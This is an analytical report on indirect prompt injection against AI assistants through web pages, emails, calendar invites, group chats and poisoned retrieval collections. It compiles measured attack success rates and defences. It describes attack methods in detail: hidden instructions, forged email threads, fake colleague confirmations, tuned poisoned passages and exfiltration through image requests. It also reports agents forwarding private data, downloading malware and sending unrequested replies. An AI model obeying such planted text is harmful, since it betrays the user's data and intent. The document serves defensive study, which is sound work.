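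A browser's same-origin policy stops code on one website from reading what the user has open on another, so code on a hotel's page cannot read the bank statement in the next tab. An assistant that can use both tabs gets around this barrier, because instructions on the hotel's page can cause it to open the bank's page and copy something out. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, analyses the problem in terms of trust zones, which are areas of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. Each of the assistant's tools, whether for fetching pages, reading files or consulting the browsing history, moves data between zones, often along paths that the developers did not intend.

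Forkast describes a 2026 flaw of this kind, named Intent Collision. The attack does not need a bug that breaks the browser's isolation, because the agent already has permission to act on every site where the user is logged in. The finding concerns what the design of these browsers allows and does not measure how often criminals exploit it.

### How many pages contain planted instructions

The largest published count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They reviewed the matches using automatic grouping and manual inspection. More than half were harmless, often because the page was discussing prompt injection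 rather than attempting it.

That left 12,075 planted instructions across 285 hosts and 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would take more than three years, on average, to reach one. But assistants do not read at random, and an attacker will write pages that they are likely to open.

Site operators had planted 81% of these instructions. Another 18% were in material that a site publishes for others, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user contributions. Cases like the hostile review on an honest booking site were therefore rare in this sample. However, Common Crawl contains little from social media or from pages behind a login, where users write most of the content.

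To better understand what the instructions were for, the researchers added about 3,300 more from two services that scan internet-connected servers. They sorted the combined 15,387 instructions by aim, and some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Planted instructions | What the model is told to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the output | 8,894 | Mostly, produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Leave the page's content alone |
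| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | Give itself away, for example with a telltale word |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Drop the task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product or treat the page as the authority |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal its instructions or other secrets |

Most of these instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software copies their pages. Fewer than one in a thousand are aimed at theft. The 1,521 attempts to improve a reputation matter more to someone looking for a hotel, because they can succeed even when the assistant can only search and cannot take other actions.

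Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and 99% of the instructions told the model outright to abandon its task. Visitors to the pages could not see 87% of them, usually because they sat in parts of a page that browsers never display. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection at that time.

The 99% figure partly reflects the search method, because a search for phrases that override instructions will mostly find injected instructions that use them. The search would have missed the staff-meeting email that OpenAI described, had it been published as a web page, because the email never told the model to disregard anything. It would also have missed injections in images, in most languages other than English, or on pages that show their planted text only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore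 present their count as a lower bound.

Google published its own study of Common Crawl in April 2026. It used software to search for familiar phrases and its Gemini model to assess whether each one seemed out of place, then had people check the results. It found pranks, requests for favourable mentions, and attempts by site owners to guide AI summaries or keep AI agents away. One site was set up to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some said to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Nobody seemed to be using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

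Google also found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the November 2025 one. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be only a few dozen pages. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

Security firms that watch live traffic have also reported attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes evidence that Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's study. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks report on injections that disguised their wording or appeared only when the page's code ran. A search of stored pages for fixed phrases could easily miss both kinds.

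### How often models obey what is already there

A planted instruction does harm only if the model follows it. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received it as HTML (the page's source code) or as a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. According to the researchers, source code and snapshots contain clues that a piece of text is hidden from human readers. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

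The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly due to failed runs. Both formats are long, and models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs, mostly because the page did not fit in the context window. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so plain text still looks worst. Its measured rate may even be too low, because stripping a page usually discards its headers and comments, where many of the injections were, and some plain-text runs may therefore have contained no injection to obey.

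Model size also mattered. Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Proprietary models such as OpenAI's followed 5 in 800 across all formats and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still carried it out.

This suggests that a deployer who wants an assistant to fetch pages could pass on only the text that a human visitor would see. This simple precaution would remove most of the injections now on the web, but it would not stop an injection written as a visible paragraph with a plausible story, and attackers would have a reason to write more of those.

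These rates also come from old, mass-produced instructions written without knowledge of which model would read them or what task it would be doing. Tests of browser agents use attacks that skilled people or software have developed for the purpose.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed series of these tests. In November 2025 it tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its models operate a browser, against an adaptive attacker. This was a program that tried and combined known techniques, changing its attacks based on how the model responded, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's original launch, and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards accounted for most of the reduction. Anthropic still described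 a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

Repeated attempts could make an attacker much more likely to succeed. In a separate benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, one very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded at least once 63% of the time (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*).

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. No attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

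In September 2026, Anthropic reported a harder test in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic built 110 browser environments that the model had not seen in training and made sure it would encounter the attack in each one, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had developed the attacks by trying them on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each model then faced ten attempts per environment, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

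The models ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, with and without a setting called auto mode. Auto mode uses probes to inspect incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
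|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Cowork always runs the probes, so its customers never have the set-up shown in the columns without safeguards. Those columns are more informative for a company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models without equivalent protection. Opus 5 is the model behind the July headline, yet attacks got through in 7 of the 110 scenarios when Anthropic removed the safeguards.

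Fable 5.1's figure includes attempts in which older models took over. Anthropic's system hands a request to an older model when a classifier suspects that it concerns cyberattacks or biology. This happened in 16% of attempts, which accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Nearly all of those 21 were against Claude Opus 4.8, which took over in 11% of attempts. That works out to about one success in six attempts when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session.

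Opus 4.8 may be a weaker model. But of the models tested, it is also the most closely related to the one the red-teamers practised on, and attacks may work best on models that resemble their original target. If so, some of the newer models' apparent resistance would disappear once someone wrote attacks specifically against them.

### Attacks written for an older model

There is a reasonable case for The Decoder's headline. An attack on auto mode has to get past one check on what the model reads and another on what it does, and in these tests only one attack on any of the four models got past both. Anthropic judged all the successful attacks low severity. The test environments also ruled out the possibility that the zeros came from models never loading the hostile page.

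The test did not include attackers who adapt to the defence. The red-teamers wrote their attacks against Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them after seeing auto mode block them. A criminal with an ordinary subscription could privately try page after page against auto mode and publish only the one that worked. Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. In Anthropic's coding tests, a stronger attacking program raised the success rate against an unprotected Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57% of attempts.

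Anthropic points out, however, that real attackers usually do not know the details of the deployment they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These points are more reassuring for a company's private set-up than for a product that anyone can buy and study.

For the same reason, the fall from 1.4% in November 2025 to zero in 2026 does not measure progress. The 2025 attacker adapted to the model and had 100 attempts per environment, while the September 2026 attacks were fixed in advance and had ten. Comparing models within the September test is sounder, and it shows a large improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, even with the older models handling some of the requests. Zero successes in 1,100 attempts is also compatible with a small success rate, which could matter for a product with millions of users.

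Other developers have been more cautious in public. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not a problem that engineers can solve once and move on from.

Other developers' browser agents are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* lists what the large developers had published by spring 2026, and only Anthropic had published a browser test. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google gave no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. The closest to a common test is a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and screen control but has no separate browser category. With 15 attempts,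 attackers had a 1.0% chance of at least one success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the successes against Fable 5.1 came in screen control.

A deployer can let an assistant look for hotels without first settling whether browser injection is solved. Comparing prices and reviews requires only search and fetching, so a hostile page can do little beyond distorting the recommendation. Booking the room requires a live browser, but that browser can run in a separate profile logged in only to the booking site. A malicious page could still make the assistant book the wrong hotel, but the assistant would not be logged in to the user's bank.

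## Evidence on email, calendars and group chat

A dishonest hotel owner who puts instructions on a web page has to wait for an assistant to visit it. An attacker who knows someone's email address can send them instructions directly, and the message will be in the inbox when the user next asks for a summary. Calendar invitations work similarly because they can appear in a calendar before its owner accepts them.

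A mailbox also holds private data that an attacker is likely to want, and usually provides a way to send that data out. One email connector is therefore often enough for an attack, while an assistant that browses the web normally needs a second tool before a hostile page can do much harm.

### What researchers have made mail assistants do

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. One email from an outside sender could make Copilot leak data from the recipient's Microsoft 365 account without the recipient clicking anything. Hive Security, a security blog, gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and calls it the first "zero-click" prompt injection shown on an AI product in commercial use. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The severity score reflects how bad an attack could be and does not measure how many people tried one.

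Turning off an assistant's ability to send email would not always stop a leak. In the Superhuman case, where one message exposed dozens of others, Willison traces the problem to a rule about where the application could load images from. The rule allowed a Google address that also hosts online forms, so an image request could send the contents of the mailbox to the attacker's form.

The staff-meeting email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT worked 50% of the time in testing, according to OpenAI. In that test, the user asked the assistant to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new-employee process. This request helped the attacker because it covered the same subject as the planted email and encouraged the assistant to follow up whatever it found. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials or a success rate for other requests,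 so the 50% applies only to this email and this request. The company also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. The security company Darktrace describes what appears to be a closely related attack, ShadowLeak, which used a ChatGPT agent connected to email to extract personal data. OpenAI has since fixed the vulnerability.

General-purpose agents have had similar problems. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, reported in October that researchers had found a way around the guardrails of the agent Manus. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* describes a test by the security firm Varonis on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. A single email got the agent to forward customer data, along with fake login credentials that Varonis had planted, to an outside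 address.

Researchers have also used calendar invitations to steer Google's assistant. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, reports that they judged countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. They reported the attacks to Google, which deployed dedicated defences. Schneier still thinks nobody can block such attacks as a class without new basic research.

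These cases show that attackers could use a stranger's message to reach a user's private data in several widely used products, though the attacker in each case was a researcher.

### What criminals have sent, and what is known to have worked

Criminals have started adding hidden instructions to ordinary fraud. Mascellino reports that the sample from a campaign Barracuda analysed in October 2026 was disguised as internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain that helped it past filters based on reputation. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the summarising assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority action. The employee would then see the criminal's request as the assistant's recommendation.

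*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a second campaign, seen on 22 October by Sublime Security, which sells email protection. The attackers sent fraudulent invoices for around $88,000, usually to a financial controller. The emails posed as messages from the target company's own founders or chief executive and included an invented chain of earlier replies. They also contained invisible text addressed to any agent that might summarise or act on them.

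However, most of the injections that criminals send by email try to persuade an AI security filter that a malicious email is harmless. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that almost all of those Sublime had seen by June were of this kind. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden text telling any language model to classify it as benign. A deployer who reads that email injections are increasing should therefore ask which kind, because a phishing email that gets past a filter still has to fool a person, while an instruction to an assistant can cause harm by itself if the assistant has the power to act.

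Counting invisible characters in emails would not reliably measure prompt injection. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, found a high-volume phishing campaign that used characters made popular by prompt injection research. The senders used them to break up suspicious words so that mail filters would miss them, not to instruct an AI.

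There is much less evidence that these attempts succeed. Barracuda did not report that any assistant had followed instructions in the emails it analysed. A researcher told IT Brew about a few dozen attempts to sway AI filters in a single week, but added, "We did not see it work". In May 2026, Darktrace knew of only a handful of confirmed victims. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that evidence of broad exploitation remained limited.

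Some successful attacks would be hard to detect. If a financial controller pays a false invoice after reading an assistant's summary, investigators will find an invoice fraud, a crime that has worked for years without AI. They would have to recover the summary and check the email's source code to learn that hidden text had played a part. The short list of known victims is therefore decent evidence that mailbox thefts are not widespread, because companies tend to notice them, but it is weak evidence about misleading summaries.

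Fraudsters can also add a hidden paragraph of instructions to a campaign they are already sending with almost no extra effort. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes an August campaign of more than a million messages, each containing a fabricated email thread to support a false invoice for nearly $50,000. Microsoft's researchers did not report any injected instructions in that campaign. If the next one includes them, the number of injection attempts could rise suddenly, whatever their success rate.

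### Controlled tests of mail agents

Experiments can measure an attack's success directly, and the simplest use an assistant that only summarises. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested one such assistant for the security firm Forcepoint, using success criteria the firm had fixed in advance. Hidden text changed the summary every time. But the summariser had no safeguards, and commercial products vary in what they pass on to the model. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that hidden text reaches the model only if the tool leaves it in when preparing the email. Removing hidden text is worthwhile, but it would not have helped in the case described in Ahmed (2026), *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, where the forged conversation was visible.

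Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with agents that can act, in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and WhatsApp. An attacking program had up to ten attempts to improve each attack against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and tried them unchanged on other agents. A second program then checked what had happened, for example whether the data had reached the attacker's account, so an agent could not pass just by saying it had refused.

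The table gives the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. Planted content is text in an email, web page or other source that the agent reads while it works.

| Agent | Planted content, all subjects | Altered tool descriptions, all subjects | All indirect attacks, office work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| OpenAI's agent kit with GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
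| Google's agent kit with Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 63.4% | 65.9% |

The planted-content rates, between a fifth and just over a quarter, are a better guide than the office-work figures to what a stranger could achieve by email alone. The office-work figures look most relevant to email, but they include attacks that tampered with the agent's tools or add-on instructions, which such a stranger cannot do. The planted-content rates may be somewhat low for email, since Chen and colleagues found agents easier to attack through Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars than through payment or travel sites.

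The rates in the table also don't measure the chance that a random malicious email will succeed. The researchers selected attacks that had already worked on another agent, which raises the rates, but nobody revised those attacks against the agents in the table, which a determined attacker would do. Developers have since replaced all three models.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by altering an action the user requested. If the user asks the agent to email a document, the attacker only has to change the recipient. The agent has legitimate permission to send the email, which would go out when the user expected and with the right attachment, but to the wrong address. A confirmation screen would help only if it showed the address and the user read it.

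Another weakness of the agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits was that they often carried out a harmful action, such as sending an email, and refused only afterwards, when refusing was of little use to the user. Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the kits' tendency to issue several tool calls in one batch.

One attack in the collection shows why it is hard to judge messages one at a time. An email put a task on the user's to-do list to update an emergency contact, and a Slack message added another to transfer a deposit to that contact. A calendar note then contained an instruction for the agent to work through the list, which was in a document the user trusted. Each request was unremarkable on its own, but together they made the attacker the emergency contact and sent them the deposit.

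Attacks succeed more often in tests devoted to email. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), attackers got agents to hand over private information in 16 of 20 trials with GPT-5.2 and 12 of 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Successes fell to 5 and 2 when the attack no longer presented the request as a matter of the agent's own protocol. That fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models give authority to text that sounds official. Twenty trials are too few to rank the models, since 12 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

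An attacker who can revise may need very few attempts. In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), the user asked only for a summary of a message about staff training. The attacker's email included an invented quotation in which the user agreed to automatic replies. The first version framed that permission too narrowly. The second broadened it, but the agent detected that it did not fit. The third named the specific action and suggested that colleagues had done the same, and the agent sent a reply in the user's name confirming that the team would attend. The harm was trivial, but the user had not asked for a reply.

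### Restricting the agent to known senders

To limit exposure to instructions injected by strangers, a deployer could let the agent read mail only from approved senders, as one of Meta's designs for an email bot does. This rule does not depend on the model's judgement, and it excludes nearly everyone who could otherwise write to the agent.

A list of approved senders may exclude the people whom a good model would have ignored anyway. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes attempts to get agents to hand over data by email. The agents rejected requests from unknown addresses however the attackers worded them. Requests that appeared to come from a team leader or direct manager worked best. Strangers' emails have succeeded in other tests, which suggests that models are less consistent than this, so the list is still useful. But it still lets through the senders whose requests an agent is most inclined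 to follow.

An attacker can pose as a trusted sender in several ways, most simply by copying a name. The invoice fraudsters Sublime reported put an executive's name in the sender field, which would get past a list that checks only names. Matching addresses is better if the mail system verifies them. Even then, a carelessly made list might automatically include the user's own address, and Barracuda's sample had the same mailbox as sender and recipient.

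Verification does not help when the account is stolen, as in the phishing campaign that Scholten and Filar describe. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an intruder asks the victim's own Copilot to explain who works for whom, find an ongoing conversation with the chief executive, and draft a message in the victim's style. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, security systems missed the attack because every email came from a genuine account with a valid login.

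An email from an approved sender can still contain text written by someone else. If Amy is on the approved-sender list and forwards a stranger's message with "can you deal with this?", the stranger's words reach the model under Amy's name. A sender check can establish only who sent the email, not who wrote each paragraph, and forged threads exploit this gap. One of Chen and colleagues' attacks used an invented thread in which the user seemed to have approved the release of confidential customer data, and the agent sent the data out.

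Checking the request against other records may be more useful than checking the sender. *ClawSafety* reports that several designs for email attacks failed before the attacks worked consistently. One agent compared the values in an email with five other files, found that the files agreed with each other but not with the email, and flagged a likely fraud. The researchers concluded that they would have to corrupt the other records too. An agent that can check a supplier's bank details against a separately maintained accounts system therefore has some protection, even against an email sent from the real manager's stolen account. It loses that protection if the accounts system takes its updates from the same mailbox.

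A list of approved senders therefore suits an assistant that arranges meetings among colleagues, where the list excludes little that the assistant needs and a stolen account could do only limited damage. It is a poor safeguard for payments. Barracuda recommends that a person approve every payment and every change to a supplier's details, whoever appears to have made the request.

### Whose messages count in a group chat

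When one person talks to an assistant, the software can safely give that person's messages the authority of the user. In a group chat, it isn't obvious whose messages should have that authority. Suppose a manager adds an assistant to a channel with seven colleagues and an outside contractor. If everyone in the channel counts as the user, the contractor can ask for the budget file with the manager's authority. If only the manager counts, the assistant must treat a colleague's request to move a meeting as information rather than an instruction, which defeats most of the purpose of adding it to the group.

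It is better for the software to check each request against the permissions of whoever made it, so that the assistant opens the budget file only for people who could open it themselves. The contractor then can't get the file by asking for it directly. But everyone's messages share one context window, so the contractor's earlier message is still there when the manager asks for something. If that message influences what the assistant does next, the software will treat the action as the manager's request and allow it. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the contractor in the customer's place. A simpler leak occurs when the assistant posts an answer that the manager is entitled to read, because everyone else in the channel can read it too.

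Group chat also lets an attacker fake agreement. In a Slack scenario from Chen and colleagues, the attacker posted a malicious link in a public channel, then posed as a colleague in a direct message confirming it. The agent read both messages, opened the link and downloaded malware, which ran on the user's machine. It had no independent way to tell that both messages came from the same person. People also rely on a second colleague's confirmation, and in an honest workplace it is a good reason to believe something.

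Bansal reports that attackers could reach OpenClaw through contacts and location pins shared in chat applications, because the software passed these to the model without marking them as untrusted. The security firm Imperva found that this could let an outsider run code through the agent, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in a release in April 2026. A contact card poses the same problem as a forwarded email, because a trustworthy colleague may share it without having read what someone else typed into its fields.

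## Evidence on retrieved documents, files and code repositories

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists persistence across queries and sessions as a feature of content planted in document collections, files and memories. For example, an employee might save a specification sheet emailed by a supplier in a shared folder that the company's assistant can search. Months later, text from the sheet could appear in the assistant's answer to a colleague who has never heard of the supplier.

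### How a document reaches the model

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual name for looking up documents and giving them to a model along with a question. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often of about a hundred words. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software stores these lists in an index.

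When a question arrives, the software makes an embedding of it too and scores every stored passage by how close its numbers are to the question's. A common score is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The retriever, which does this matching, picks the highest-scoring passages, typically five or ten. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question alongside each candidate passage and reorders the passages. The software then pastes the selected passages into the context window, and the model answers.

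The score reflects what a passage is about. It takes no account of who wrote the passage or whether it is true.

Some newer systems let the model run the search itself. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft design in which the model can search a company's documents, open one, look for a phrase inside it, and search again if the results are poor.

### An attacker has to succeed twice

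A planted passage does nothing if the retriever never selects it, and it does nothing if the model reads it and answers correctly anyway. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the first study of this kind of attack, treated these as two separate conditions. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retriever selects the passage) × P(model gives the attacker's answer once it has the passage)

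Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured both parts. Korn took 921 factual questions and 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia, and added one plainly written false passage for each question. The retriever put the false passage in its top ten for about 61.5% of the questions. When it did, the model, GPT-5-mini, gave the false answer 52.1% of the time:

0.615 × 0.521 ≈ 0.32

The overall rate was 32.8%. The small difference probably comes from questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer without seeing the passage. Korn then tried passages written to match the question closely and to discredit sources that gave the right answer. The retriever selected almost all of these passages, and the model followed 83.0% of those selected, so the product of the two rates rose to about 1.00 × 0.83 = 0.83.

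A deployer can lower the attack's success rate by reducing either how often the retriever selects the false passages or how often they mislead the model. If the retriever had selected the plain false passages for only 10% of questions, the attack would have succeeded about 5% of the time with the same model.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) got a result that seems to conflict with Korn's. In 11 collections, they planted an instruction to give a fixed answer, and the retriever never put it in the top five results. The findings probably differ because Korn's passages were about the same subjects as the questions, while this instruction had no particular subject. A stranger who plants a generic instruction in a document store will therefore probably achieve nothing, but a false statement on a subject that staff ask about has a good chance of reaching the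 model.

An attacker can get a planted instruction retrieved by paying to use the same embedding model as the target, since many are commercial services open to anyone. Chang and colleagues used such access to find a few extra words that raised the instruction's score, for about 21 cents per question on OpenAI's service. The retriever then selected the instruction almost every time on most collections. Results were uneven when the attacker had to guess which embedding model the target used. In one demonstration, a user asked an assistant to summarise emails on a common subject, and a single planted email led GPT-4o to send out the user's login keys in around 80% of trials.

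### How many planted passages it takes

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The eight models they tested gave the attacker's chosen answer 88% to 99% of the time. Giving the attacker full access to the retriever made little difference.

The retriever returned only five passages per question, so five planted passages could fill all five places, even in a collection of millions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. They thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could always outnumber the true passages, so they designed an attack that needs only one planted passage. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, also planted one document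 per question, written as a report that new findings had overturned the accepted answer.

None of the attackers in this table used any knowledge of the retriever.

| Test | Genuine passages in the collection | Planted per question | Attack success rate, share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 5 | 88–99% |
| Zhang and colleagues, as Korn reports it | 2.7 million | 1 | 95–97% |
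| Korn, plain false passage | 2.7 million | 1 | 32.8% |
| Korn, crafted passage | 2.7 million | 1 | 83.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | 115 to 9,139 | 1 | 61–91% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. For one set of questions, Lu and colleagues searched an index of 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was false. All of these attackers also knew the question in advance, which is a strong assumption for an obscure query but a reasonable one for a predictable question, such as how staff claim travel expenses. Most of the models were small or are now old, and stronger ones may resist better.

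Chang and colleagues found that the success of their tuned text depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question. They saw no relationship between success and the size of the collection. A model is therefore easier to mislead about parental leave when the company has a single thin page on it than when it has several good ones, however many unrelated files the company keeps.

The rates also depend on what counts as success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on a small model, Llama-3-8B, using two sets of 100 questions. With one planted passage, 60 answers in the first set and 64 in the second contained the attacker's answer, but a second model judged that only 35 and 42 of these, respectively, endorsed it. Some of the others mentioned the false claim to question it. In the first set, 17 answers had contained the attacker's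 answer before any passage was planted.

With five planted passages, the counts rose to 96 and 92. Simple matching is probably more reliable then, since the model may have no true passage that contradicts the false ones. When Zou and colleagues checked some of their matches by hand, the rates changed by no more than eight percentage points.

### Retrieval designs that make poisoning harder

Several changes to the retriever make attacks written for a simpler one much less successful. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding document splitting and reranking to a basic system cut the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack from 84–93% to 12–17%. Splitting can cut a planted document at a point that weakens the attack, and a reranker ranks passages higher when they answer the question on their own. An attack designed for both steps succeeded 89–96%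 of the time. These figures are oddly similar across six very different models, so the direction of the effects deserves more weight than their size.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes the same pattern with keyword search. Combining keyword search with embedding search cut one attack's success rate from 38% to zero in 50 trials, but an attack tuned to both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.

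Letting the model search repeatedly also helped. In Korn's test, the crafted passages succeeded on 83.0% of questions when GPT-5-mini received a single set of results, and on 45.9% when it controlled its own searches. For the plain false passages, the rate fell from 32.8% to 11.4%. A model that can search again may find other sources that contradict the false one. Wikipedia suits this approach because it often repeats a fact in several articles, and Korn kept only questions for which the retriever could find a correct passage. But a company's limit on hotel spending may appear in just one document, which leaves the model nothing to compare it with.

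Detectors can fail when the attacker plants more passages. Dahal and Xiong tested two that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. On one set of questions, each caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. A single planted passage contrasted with the four genuine ones retrieved alongside it, but there was much less contrast when planted passages filled the results.

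Dahal and Xiong also added an instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the instruction raised the model's endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on the other. They tested only one small model, so the result may not hold for stronger ones, but a deployer should test such a warning before relying on it.

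### Who can write to an internal collection

A store of company documents sounds like something that only employees write. In practice, much of its text may come from outside:

- Employees upload contracts, CVs and brochures that other people wrote.
- Software copies in files from synced services such as a shared drive, including folders that a client or contractor can edit.
- Support tickets contain whatever a customer typed. A firm that indexes old tickets so that its assistant can reuse the solutions has opened its collection to every customer.
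- Staff paste text from websites into wiki pages and reports, where it looks like their own work.

An attacker can get text into an internal collection without breaking into any system. Web text can also be malicious before a company copies it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Splitting documents into passages makes it harder to see who wrote them. A passage from the middle of a supplier's brochure may not name the supplier, so unless the software stores the source with each passage, the model receives text that looks much like a passage from the staff handbook. A deployer could separate its indexes by who can write to them, and answer questions about company policy only from documents that a responsible employee has published.

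Such precautions are useful even if nobody attacks. Korn's plain false passages stand in for the errors that any organisation accumulates, such as outdated entries and conflicting versions of a policy.

### Harm from a model that cannot act

A model that can't send, buy or delete anything can still give a wrong answer. The most direct evidence comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which tested five models on six industrial paperwork tasks, such as summarising chemical hazards from a supplier's safety sheet, extracting prices from quotes, and turning technicians' notes into repair orders. The models could only write a document. The researchers hid an injection in the source document in half of the 3,000 trials and added it to the end of the prompt in the other half.

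Each injection was meant to leave a marker in the output, such as a particular phrase, and a program searched for it. By this measure, 1,953 injections (65.1%) succeeded.

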